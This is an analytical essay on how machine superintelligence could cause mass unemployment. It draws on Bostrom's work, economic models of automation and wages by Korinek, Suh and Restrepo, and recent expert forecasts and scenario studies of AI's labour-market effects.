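# The social and economic harms of a transition to machine superintelligence, and how to prepare for them

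## Bostrom's claim and what mass unemployment means

Machine superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking. In most accounts, it comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The transition is the period, of unknown length, in which AI goes from doing some human work to being able to do almost all of it.

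Many researchers have studied whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system, but other harms would follow even if every system did what its owner asked. Most households live mainly on wages, and governments get much of their revenue from taxing those wages, so a technology that replaces human work cheaply would disrupt both household and government budgets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, has argued that the economic effects would be revolutionary and that societies should work out how to manage them.

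### The claim in Bostrom's writings

Bostrom makes the economic argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a "multipolar" world where many superintelligent systems compete and none takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the assumptions behind the scenario: cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and the law protects property strongly. Because employers in this scenario can copy a machine worker as easily as a piece of software, human wages fall towards the cost of running the machine, which may be less than a person needs to stay alive.

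Bostrom compares human workers with horses, in a passage that the blog Afflictor reprinted. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Bostrom calls the analogy inexact, and the chapter names capital and political power as two things people have that horses lack. Capital means machines, buildings, computing power and other assets that earn income for their owners. In Bostrom's scenario, total income is enormous and capital earns practically all of it. People who own some capital become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or state redistribution.

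Bostrom's claim is that the economy would produce far more than before, but most people would lose the wages that usually give them their share of it. Both predictions depend on conditions, including light regulation. A government could change that, so the scenario describes what would happen if nobody managed the transition.

Bostrom made the point more briefly in a reply to a reader on Reddit, preserved in Afflictor's *I Think Eventually We Will Have Technological Unemployment*. Bostrom wrote that machines will "eventually" do most things more cheaply than people, who will then have to live on capital income and transfers, but gave no date. Bostrom also distinguished two problems that a single unemployment figure combines: the loss of income, which Bostrom regards as a matter of distribution, and the loss of self-respect and social status, which money alone would not repair.

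The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the guide quotes, doesn't accept the first step. He expects smart machines always to complement some people's work, and those people to grow very rich and hire others as something like personal servants. The guide comments that this may differ less from Bostrom's view than it sounds. That seems partly right, because although most people keep a job in Cowen's version, the job depends on what a wealthy minority wants to buy.

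The guide closes with questions for further research. One of them is which policies might help a society with permanent, almost complete unemployment.

### How the policy paper argues

Bostrom approached that question from the perspective of government with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, two colleagues at the Oxford institute. They wrote a first version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* in 2016 and revised it over the next two years, and Oxford University Press published it in a 2020 collection. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) picture cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. The three researchers assume all this without arguing that it is likely, and they invite readers who think the assumption is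 mistaken to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. The paper is about the consequences of superintelligence, so it can't be cited as evidence that superintelligence is coming.

Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction people should shift their views about what a state owes its citizens if certain special circumstances hold. They do not try to settle which of the competing views is right. Someone who gives economic equality an emphasis *X* today should, under circumstances *Y*, give it an emphasis *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The function *f* may add a fixed amount to everybody's *X*, or it may do something more complicated, such as changing which kinds of inequality matter. They call the method a vector field approach because a diagram with an arrow at every starting position, showing the recommended shift, resembles a vector field in mathematics.

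For example, suppose one voter wants unemployment benefit to be low and brief, so that people go back to work, and another wants it to be generous. If machines do nearly all work for less than a human wage, the first voter's reason mostly no longer applies, because there is little work to go back to. Both voters then have reason to favour more support than before, though they may still disagree about how much. Bostrom and colleagues argue similarly about a guaranteed basic income. They think it would threaten the supply of labour today, but that a rich enough economy could fund it from a small fraction of its output.

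The method works only where the arrows point in roughly the same direction. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would be just a lookup table. They also exclude any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as telling rivals to attack each other sooner. They group the rest under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Mass unemployment bears mainly on efficiency and allocation.

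Bostrom and colleagues include the case against turbulence under efficiency. By turbulence they mean the losses that occur when change runs faster than institutions can absorb. Existing agreements weaken, and long-range planning gets harder, so people and states miss gains they could have made by cooperating. Within a country, a legislature may rush through a bad rule, or a good rule may go out of date before it has had any effect. They expect worse problems between countries, where institutions are weaker and a new norm or treaty typically takes years or decades. Some of the damage would be a temporary loss of welfare, but some might last if a hurried choice sets a society on a worse path. They conclude that, other things equal, societies should minimise turbulence or manage it well.

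The qualifier "other things equal" matters because the same list of goals includes fast progress, partly so that people alive now can enjoy the benefits, which might include much longer lives. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how to weigh the two goals against each other, estimate how large the losses from turbulence would be, or give a historical case to measure them against. In discussing process, they accept either governments that can decide much faster or some means of slowing the technology so that ordinary governments can keep up. Their argument gives a reason to care about the speed of job losses, but it does not show that slower is better overall.

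### Concentration and permutation

Turbulence can also change how wealth and influence are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two effects. *Concentration* means that income or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. *Permutation* means that future wealth and influence depend less on present wealth and influence. In the extreme case, a person's rank before the transition would not help predict their rank afterwards.

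Permutation and concentration can each happen without the other. If ten rich families swapped fortunes with ten poor ones, that would be permutation alone, because the distribution of wealth wouldn't change. If the owners of capital doubled their money while wages disappeared, wealth would become more concentrated with little reshuffling at the top.

Replacing workers with machines would concentrate wealth and power mainly by lowering the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so inequality rises when the labour share falls, unless something offsets it. Power could also become concentrated if the first-mover advantage is so strong that whoever controls the first superintelligent system can decide what happens next. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated security could let a regime do without public support.

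Permutation happens because radical technical change rewards people who happen to be well placed or who make a lucky bet, and erodes other people's skills, investments and businesses. Investors can protect themselves to a degree by diversifying. But many promising companies are closed to outsiders, a new kind of asset may gain most of its value before anyone can buy it, and someone who gambles and wins may still overtake an investor with a perfectly diversified fortune. Workers are much less able to protect themselves, because most have one set of skills as their main asset and can't diversify across careers.

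Mass unemployment would probably both change who is richer than whom and widen the gap between rich and poor. A well-paid accountant with a mortgage and few shares could become poorer than a retired neighbour with a modest portfolio, while the largest shareholders move further ahead of both.

Bostrom and colleagues claim that extreme forms of concentration and permutation are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, without claiming that either is likely. They admit that they cannot fully justify even this. They also argue that most actors would do well to agree now on a kind of insurance, a scheme that shares out part of the gains whoever ends up with them, because nobody yet knows for certain who will gain and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. This seems to me the paper's most useful idea for anyone planning ahead, because it implies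 that the agreement should be made before it becomes clear who will gain.

 Once the winners know who they are, they have less reason to sign.

The paper supplies tests for a plan but names no policies, so a government would still have to write the plan. It leaves concrete proposals to further research and suggests that each will need to fit a particular actor's powers and political limits. The abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, says the same. One reader fairly complained, in *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, that it was unclear what share of the important goals the three thought they had covered.

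### Three job statistics

A plan for mass unemployment needs a measure of it, and the familiar one can mislead. Statisticians divide adults into three groups: people with a job, people without one who are looking and available for work, and everyone else, including most students and retired people. The first two groups make up the labour force. Three rates follow from this division:

- The *unemployment rate* is the share of the labour force that has no job.
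- The *participation rate* is the share of all adults who are in the labour force.
- The *employment rate* is the share of all adults who have a job. American statisticians call it the employment-population ratio.

In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and the participation rate 61.8 percent, according to International Business Times UK, in *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The labour force numbered 170.5 million, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the employment rate at 59.3 percent. Any two of the rates fix the third:

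employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

For November that gives 0.618 × 0.96, or 59.3 percent, which matches the published figure.

If 60 percent of workers had no job and participation stayed at about 62 percent, about 25 percent of adults would have work (0.62 × 0.40). At 80 percent unemployment, the share would be about 12 percent (0.62 × 0.20). With the American labour force of November 2026, 102 million people would be unemployed and 68 million would have jobs at the lower rate, and 136 million would be unemployed and 34 million would have jobs at the higher rate. Roughly 164 million have jobs now.

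Those figures assume that everyone without a job keeps looking for one, which is hard to believe when there are few jobs. People who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the unemployment rate falls even though nobody has found work. The last column below shows the 60 percent case if nine in ten of the jobless stop looking.

| Per 100 adults | November 2026 | 60% unemployment | 80% unemployment | 60% case, nine in ten stop looking |
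|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a job | 59.3 | 24.7 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| Looking for a job | 2.5 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 3.7 |
| Outside the labour force | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 71.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 60% | 80% | 13% |

If 36 of the 37 jobless people stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would return to 4 percent, its level in November 2026, even though only a quarter of adults would have jobs.

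A mild version of this is visible in recent American data. ConsumerAffairs reported in *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people from 7.8 to 6.9 million. Over the same year the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million, so the number of people in work hardly changed. In May, Malay Mail (2026) had already reported that participation was at its lowest since the mid-1970s, excluding the pandemic, while the unemployment rate held steady. None of this shows that AI is pushing people out. Economists pointed to retirement and tighter immigration as possible causes, and International Business Times UK notes that the monthly figures cannot establish why people left.

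In November, 5.5 million Americans outside the labour force wanted to work. Counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4 to about 7 percent. Only 328,000 of them were officially classed as discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them. In a society with 60 percent unemployment, that belief would usually be correct, and the number of discouraged workers could grow to tens of millions.

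The employment rate avoids this problem, since a person who gives up looking still counts as an adult without a job. But someone who works a few hours a week counts as fully employed. In November, 4.5 million Americans worked part-time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find a full-time job. If firms responded to falling demand for labour by cutting hours before staff, the employment rate would be late to show it. The rate also falls as a population ages, regardless of AI, so a government watching for the effects of AI would want to track the rate for people of working age, along with hours worked.

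### Where the 60 to 80 percent figure stands

The range of 60 to 80 percent unemployment is a planning case with no probability attached. Bank supervisors similarly use severe scenarios to test whether a bank would survive a deep recession, without predicting that one will come. The range does not come from Bostrom. Bostrom and colleagues give no unemployment rate, and the chapter in *Superintelligence* goes directly to the limiting case in which labour earns practically nothing.

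For planning, mass unemployment is easiest to define as only 12 to 25 percent of adults being employed, whatever the unemployment rate. This is less extreme than Bostrom's limit but in some ways more awkward, because the old institutions keep running on the wages and taxes of a substantial minority while most of the people they serve can no longer live by work.

An unemployment percentage also doesn't show how quickly the economy reached it. An economy that reached 60 percent unemployment over thirty years could let many workers retire without replacing them and steer young people elsewhere. If it took three years, unemployment offices built for a few percent of the workforce would have to support people in mid-career, with debts and children. The case against turbulence applies most strongly to the faster rise, so a planner has to specify how fast unemployment rises as well as how high.

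## Why machines that can do almost any work could end most paid jobs

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In their models, firms assign each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. Machines usually take over only some of an occupation's tasks at a time, and workers move to the tasks that remain. Two centuries of automation have not ended paid work, so anyone who predicts mass unemployment has to explain what would be different this time.

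### How firms divide work between people and machines

Suppose a person earns a wage *w* per hour. A machine that costs *p* per hour to run needs *m* hours to do what the person does in one. The firm uses the machine when

*m* × *p* < *w*

If a clerk costs $30 an hour, and software can do an hour of the clerk's work with two hours of computer time at $2 an hour, the software costs $4 and the firm automates. If a plumber costs $60 an hour and a robot that can do the same work costs $200 an hour, the plumber keeps the job. But if the robot's cost halves every year, it falls to $50 after two years, and the plumber then keeps the work only by accepting $50 or less. The cost rule therefore also caps pay, so nobody can for long charge more than *m* × *p* for work a machine does equally well.

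Automation displaces workers, but it also makes things cheaper, so people buy more of them. For example, a service might consist of ten tasks, each of which takes a worker one hour at $30, for a total cost of $300. If machines take over six of the tasks at $5 each, the cost falls to $150, and each sale needs four hours of work instead of ten. Customers would have to buy 2.5 times as much to keep total hours of work the same. If they bought only twice as much, spending the same total as before, hours would fall by a fifth. Some of the displaced workers would then find jobs elsewhere, often in new kinds of work. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

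If machines take over all ten tasks, the price falls to $50 and sales may rise sharply, but each extra sale needs no human work. Higher demand, the usual remedy for lost jobs, therefore stops creating jobs in that service.

New kinds of work might not help at that stage either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) points out that a new job mostly recombines old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging it. If machines already have all the abilities a new job requires, they can do it as soon as it exists.

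*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models the change with a simple equation. In an industrial economy, output is *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Firms can build more capital quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly, so labour is scarce and its pay has risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. With AGI and capable robots, output becomes *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* is machines that do what workers do, so firms can add labour by building more machines.

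### Wages that rise and then collapse

Pay might not fall steadily before that point. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level, only people can do the rest, and the level rises over time. Tasks also complement one another, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

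Early automation raises wages in this model. Machines turn out their share of the tasks in bulk, and workers concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes more valuable. Later there are too few such tasks to go round. Labour stays scarce only while

*K* / *L* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Past that point, some workers have to go back to competing with machines. Because workers are interchangeable in the basic model, everyone's pay then falls to what an equivalent machine earns.

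In one of their illustrations, there is ten times as much effective capital as labour, and tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Putting those values into their formulas gives the figures below, with output and wages in an economy without automation both set to 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
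| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages fall by almost three-quarters as the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 85 to 90 percent, while output is still growing. A government that watched only average pay would see it rise until machines could do about four-fifths of all tasks, and would then have very little time to respond.

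The table holds capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and harder tasks never run out, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth reaches 18 percent a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

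So the speed of automation matters even if some work always remains for people. In these simulations, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. At 18 percent they stop growing, and above that they collapse. In a revised version of the paper, Korinek and Suh say more generally that there is always enough work if automation is slow enough.

I don't read the dates as forecasts, since nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are or whether that complexity has a limit. The results also depend a good deal on the model's other assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow version. If machines also speed up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse, because each hour of work produces more.

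Korinek and Suh extend the basic model by letting workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Machines then overtake the less skilled first. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, and everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. This extension comes closer than the basic model to a society in which a minority still have jobs.

### Pay tied to the price of computing power

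In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo starts with an economy in which computers can already do any kind of work, and asks where pay would settle. A job that can be automated may still not be worth automating, because computing power, or compute, is limited and has other uses.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Food, energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. As compute becomes abundant, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely in human hands. Either way, there is a ceiling on pay:

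wage ≤ price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

The second term refers to the most computationally demanding work the person can do. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes five hours on a chip that rents for $4 an hour, the bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour. If better software cuts the chip time to half an hour, that limit falls to $2 an hour. Restrepo assumes that both terms eventually settle above zero, so wages do too. People doing supplementary work earn less than the limit, since otherwise someone would automate it.

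Total income keeps growing with the supply of compute, but pay does not, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain, which would put all the brains on Earth together at about 10<sup>28</sup> at most. The estimates he cites for computers are about 10<sup>21</sup> for all those in the world today and up to 10<sup>54</sup> for those of the far future.

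Even so, Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. In an efficient economy, total output couldn't rise if a representative sample of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to. Their earnings outside the zone must therefore be at least the value of what they would produce inside it.

The proof is less reassuring than it seems, because "before AGI" here means an economy with no compute at all. In the table above, too, the wage under full automation equals the wage under none, and both are far below the peak in between. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that a gain between no automation and complete automation does not establish a gain from today's partial automation. The zone would also have to bid against the AGI economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts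 that the proof fails if such things are scarce, but argues that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. A rise in that total would be little help to tenants, who get none of the income from land. And because the result concerns the sum of all wages, many individuals could lose even if it holds.

How suddenly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers can then earn a large premium until a machine can do the last task that only they could do. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and software to limit that of others.

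### Comparative advantage and the horse

A common reply is that people will always have something worth doing, however good machines become. This relies on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Under this principle, a task should go to the side that gives up less by doing it, which may be the side that is worse at it.

Suppose a machine can write ten letters in an hour or spend the hour on drug design worth $1,000, while a person can write one letter an hour. Each letter the machine writes costs $100 in lost drug design, so it makes sense to pay a person up to $100 an hour to write letters. Now suppose machines multiply until the best alternative use of a machine's hour is worth only $10. Each machine-written letter then costs $1, so hiring a person still makes sense, but only at up to $1 an hour.

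Comparative advantage therefore shows that jobs can exist, but not that they pay a living wage. Korinek makes this point in reply to the economics writer Noah Smith. Both sides may gain from trade, but the terms can turn sharply against one of them. Restrepo adds that machines would not leave all the letters to people. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. If letters were a bottleneck, a fixed number of human writers would hold back growth until machines wrote letters too.

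A dollar an hour might be enough to live on if necessities became almost free, but Korinek warns against counting on that. Computers and robots could become much cheaper while housing, energy and food became more expensive relative to wages, partly because the supply of land is fixed.

Korinek also uses Bostrom's comparison with horses. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people and engines in some tasks, but most lost their jobs because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them.

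People differ from working horses in more ways than the two that Bostrom named, capital and political power. Horses mainly supplied pulling power and could not retrain when engines supplied that power more cheaply. People can switch among thousands of tasks, so the comparison holds only if machines can do nearly all of them. Unlike horses, people are also customers, and they may choose to buy from one another. Much of the work that horses still do, such as racing and riding lessons, exists because the customer wants a horse. The human case is harder in one way, though, because people whose work loses its value still need an income, whereas owners bred fewer horses once the animals were no longer worth their upkeep.

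### When low pay becomes unemployment

The models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo have no unemployment because wages fall until everyone has work. The bad outcome in these models is a job that pays very little. Real workers could end up in such jobs or in none, depending on laws, benefits and employers' habits.

Suppose cheap machines have reduced the value of someone's work to $9 an hour. If the minimum wage is $15, any employer who hires that person will lose money. Someone who receives the equivalent of $10 an hour in unemployment benefits, and would lose it all by starting work, would be poorer in a $9 job. Employers also pay for recruitment, training, insurance and supervision. If these come to $4 an hour, only $5 is left for the worker, and if the value of the work falls below $4, the employer would lose money even if the worker were unpaid. Tawil observes that AI systems need no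 healthcare and incur no payroll tax, which widens the cost gap between them and human workers.

Wage rigidity adds to the problem when change is fast. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, because contracts prevent it or because resentful staff work less well. It is easier to freeze pay and let inflation reduce its value. At 3 percent inflation, a freeze takes about 23 years to halve a real wage. If the cost of the competing machine halves every year, the firm will dismiss people long before their real wages have fallen that far.

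The unemployment rate in the planning case is therefore partly a result of policy. A government that abolished its minimum wage and its benefits might turn much of the 60 percent unemployment into jobs paying a few dollars an hour. Unemployment would fall, but households would still lose nearly as much income.

### What could keep people in work

The planning case would be too pessimistic if more than 40 percent of the workforce kept their jobs, and too optimistic if fewer than 20 percent did. The remaining jobs could come from several kinds of work. For example, if manual work employed 20 percent of the workforce, legally protected posts 5 percent, and services in which buyers want a person another 20 percent, the total would be 45 percent.

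Physical jobs may last longer than cognitive ones, because software can spread in days but robots need factories, materials and maintenance. Tawil expects construction and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future, and Korinek, writing in 2024, thought robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment moves from cognitive occupations to all other occupations, where wages grow faster than they would without AI.

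Physical work alone could keep more than 40 percent of the workforce employed only if there were that many physical jobs and robots remained clumsier or more expensive than people in nearly all of them. Pay would also have to hold up as millions of former office workers applied. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall because workers crowd into the remaining tasks in this way.

Computing costs could protect some desk jobs in the same way. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Ten years of halving divides a cost by about a thousand, so automation would have to start out far more expensive than people. That is plausible for a system built for one small task in one firm, but less so for a general-purpose model that thousands of firms rent.

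Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be worth automating, because compute has more important uses. Fortune (2026) presented this as a claim that most human work won't be automated, but the paper only raises the possibility. Even in work that isn't automated, pay can't exceed the cost of replacing the worker with a machine, so people could live on their wages only if that cost stayed above the cost of living.

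Adoption may be slow because firms have to reorganise before they can use a new technology well, and they may not trust it. Tawil describes some researchers who expect adoption to take decades. If a system is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows which 1 percent is wrong, someone may still have to check everything. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to become reliable.

Part of this case has weakened quickly. Tawil cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In March 2026 the best system matched professional work on 4.17 percent of them. In November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent when it announced Claude Fable 5.2. The organisational obstacles remain, but they mostly delay job losses. If adoption took 30 years at an even pace and no new work appeared, employment would drop below 40 percent after 18 years. Korinek expects shorter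 delays where competition is strong, so consultants and car workers would lose their jobs sooner than government employees. Slow adoption could keep employment above 40 percent permanently only if firms that kept their staff could survive indefinitely against cheaper rivals that did not.

Checking and supervising machines also creates jobs, but perhaps too few to replace those lost. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them. If the whole economy followed that ratio, a quarter of the jobs would remain, which is within the range of the planning case. Output would then have to grow by 60 percent, with no further labour savings, for the number of jobs to reach 40 percent of its original level.

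**Legal requirements.** Korinek points out that current law requires politicians, judges and company officers to be human, and that regulations reserve many medical and legal services for qualified people. Some of these people may become what Korinek calls a "human veneer", passing on a machine's advice unchanged because their changes would often make it worse.

A rule that a doctor must sign each diagnosis protects far fewer jobs than a rule that limits how many a doctor may sign in a day. To hold employment above 40 percent, the law would have to cover ordinary occupations as well as prominent ones, and require hours of human work as well as a signature. Voters would also have to keep such rules in place after machines became cheaper and better. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough tasks for people could keep wages growing, though the country would give up an increasing share of its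 possible output.

Some paid jobs may survive because buyers want a person to do them. Spectators want to watch human athletes, many believers want a human priest, and some parents will want a human to look after their children. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what the audience pays for. If so, the ceiling on pay does not apply. Restrepo is less convinced, and asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system was always available, had perfect information about them and matched the best therapists in the world. Korinek expects this preference to become more expensive to keep as machine alternatives improve.

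I find this argument the most persuasive because it can hold even if machines are better at everything. Employing people also becomes easier to afford as a country gets richer. Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with workers receiving 66 percent of national income. At that share, employing 40 percent of the workforce at today's average pay would cost about 26 percent of today's national income, but 2.6 percent of an income ten times as large.

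Buyers would have to choose to spend that much on human work, and the work would have to employ a lot of people. Sport and music probably wouldn't, since one performer can entertain millions, but care, teaching and hospitality might. Buyers would also need money. If most households had lost their wages, the buyers would mainly be owners of capital and people living on public payments, so the number of these jobs would depend on how widely the country shared its income.

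## What has been forecast, and where the forecasts stop

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on jobs put unemployment well below 60 percent. In a large expert survey, the typical economist expected about half of American adults to be working in 2050 even if AI advances very fast. The most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic has 12 percent unemployment in 2030. One detailed scenario does go as far as the planning case, but its main purpose is to recommend an international agreement on AI, and its employment figures assume that the agreement exists.

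### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI could do in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks do, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the machine is as cheap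 and reliable as a person, though firms might still be slow to use it.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. They then made two kinds of forecast for the economy, one with everything considered and one assuming a particular scenario came true. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the participation rate to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to AI, equivalent to 10 million jobs. With the 6 percent unemployment that the economists also forecast for this scenario, about 52 percent of adults would have a job (0.55 × 0.94), compared with 59 percent in November 2026.

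That is a surprisingly small change for a world in which machines can do most human work at least as cheaply as people. Economists explained their forecasts partly by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips to slow AI down, and several pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. A few said that rapid progress might lead to a "post-work economy", with large numbers of people leaving the workforce.

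Economists were much less certain about labor force participation when they assumed rapid progress. Their 80 percent interval for 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly, they saw a one in ten chance of participation below 45.5 percent. Even with participation at 45.5 percent, unemployment would have to reach about 45 percent before only a quarter of adults had jobs. The planning case is therefore far outside the range that economists considered likely, even in the fastest of the three scenarios.

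Karger and colleagues also worked out where the experts' disagreement comes from. A consistent overall forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts for each scenario:

overall forecast = sum of (probability of each scenario × outcome expected in it)

Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55 percent if progress is rapid and 60 percent otherwise. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. Their overall forecasts are 59.5 and 58 percent, a gap of 1.5 points. Now suppose both put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent, but one expects participation of 55 percent in that case and the other expects 35 percent. Their overall forecasts are 59.3 and 56.5 percent, a gap of 2.8 points.

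Experts in the survey disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. They also disagreed more within their own groups than between them, so it is too simple to describe economists as calm and technologists as alarmed.

AI has improved quickly since the survey closed, and an economist who answered it today might well put the probability of the rapid scenario above 14 percent. But for someone who expects participation of 55 percent under rapid progress and 60 percent otherwise, raising that probability from 14 to 50 percent lowers the overall forecast by less than two percentage points. Evidence about what firms do once they have very capable systems could change the forecast much more.

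### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors. Their model converts assumptions about AI into figures for the American economy up to the start of 2030, so that people who disagree can see which assumption they disagree about. They assign no probabilities to the assumptions or the results. Anthropic sells AI, though the five economists state that the views are their own.

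The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who hold about 62 percent of jobs, are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. In the model, AI can take over their tasks but not those of the other group, which includes builders and electricians. The user chooses how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how much of that work people use it for, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. Other settings control how many new tasks appear for people and how quickly displaced cognitive workers find jobs in the other group.

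| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
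| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 percent of all work in the economy (0.5 × 0.6), or about half of what cognitive workers do. The Anthropic team's starting values for mid-2026 give 1.4 percent (0.14 × 0.10), so the scenario requires a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years. That is very fast, although the team points out that people took up chatbots faster than the scenario assumes.

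Cognitive employment then falls by 21.5 percent. For every 100 people in the labour force, about 13 cognitive jobs disappear. Roughly five of those workers find work in the other group and eight become unemployed. Annual growth reaches 15.4 percent, and unemployment is higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

These unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly pay falls. When demand for cognitive workers drops, employers would still hire all of them at some lower wage. The team assumes that half of the gap between the actual wage and that lower wage closes each year. If pay adjusted instantly, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would end up 42 percent below their path without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, their wages would be 3 percent above that path and 24 percent would be unemployed.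 Across these tests, unemployment in the whole economy ranges from 3.1 to 15.2 percent, even though AI's capabilities are the same in each.

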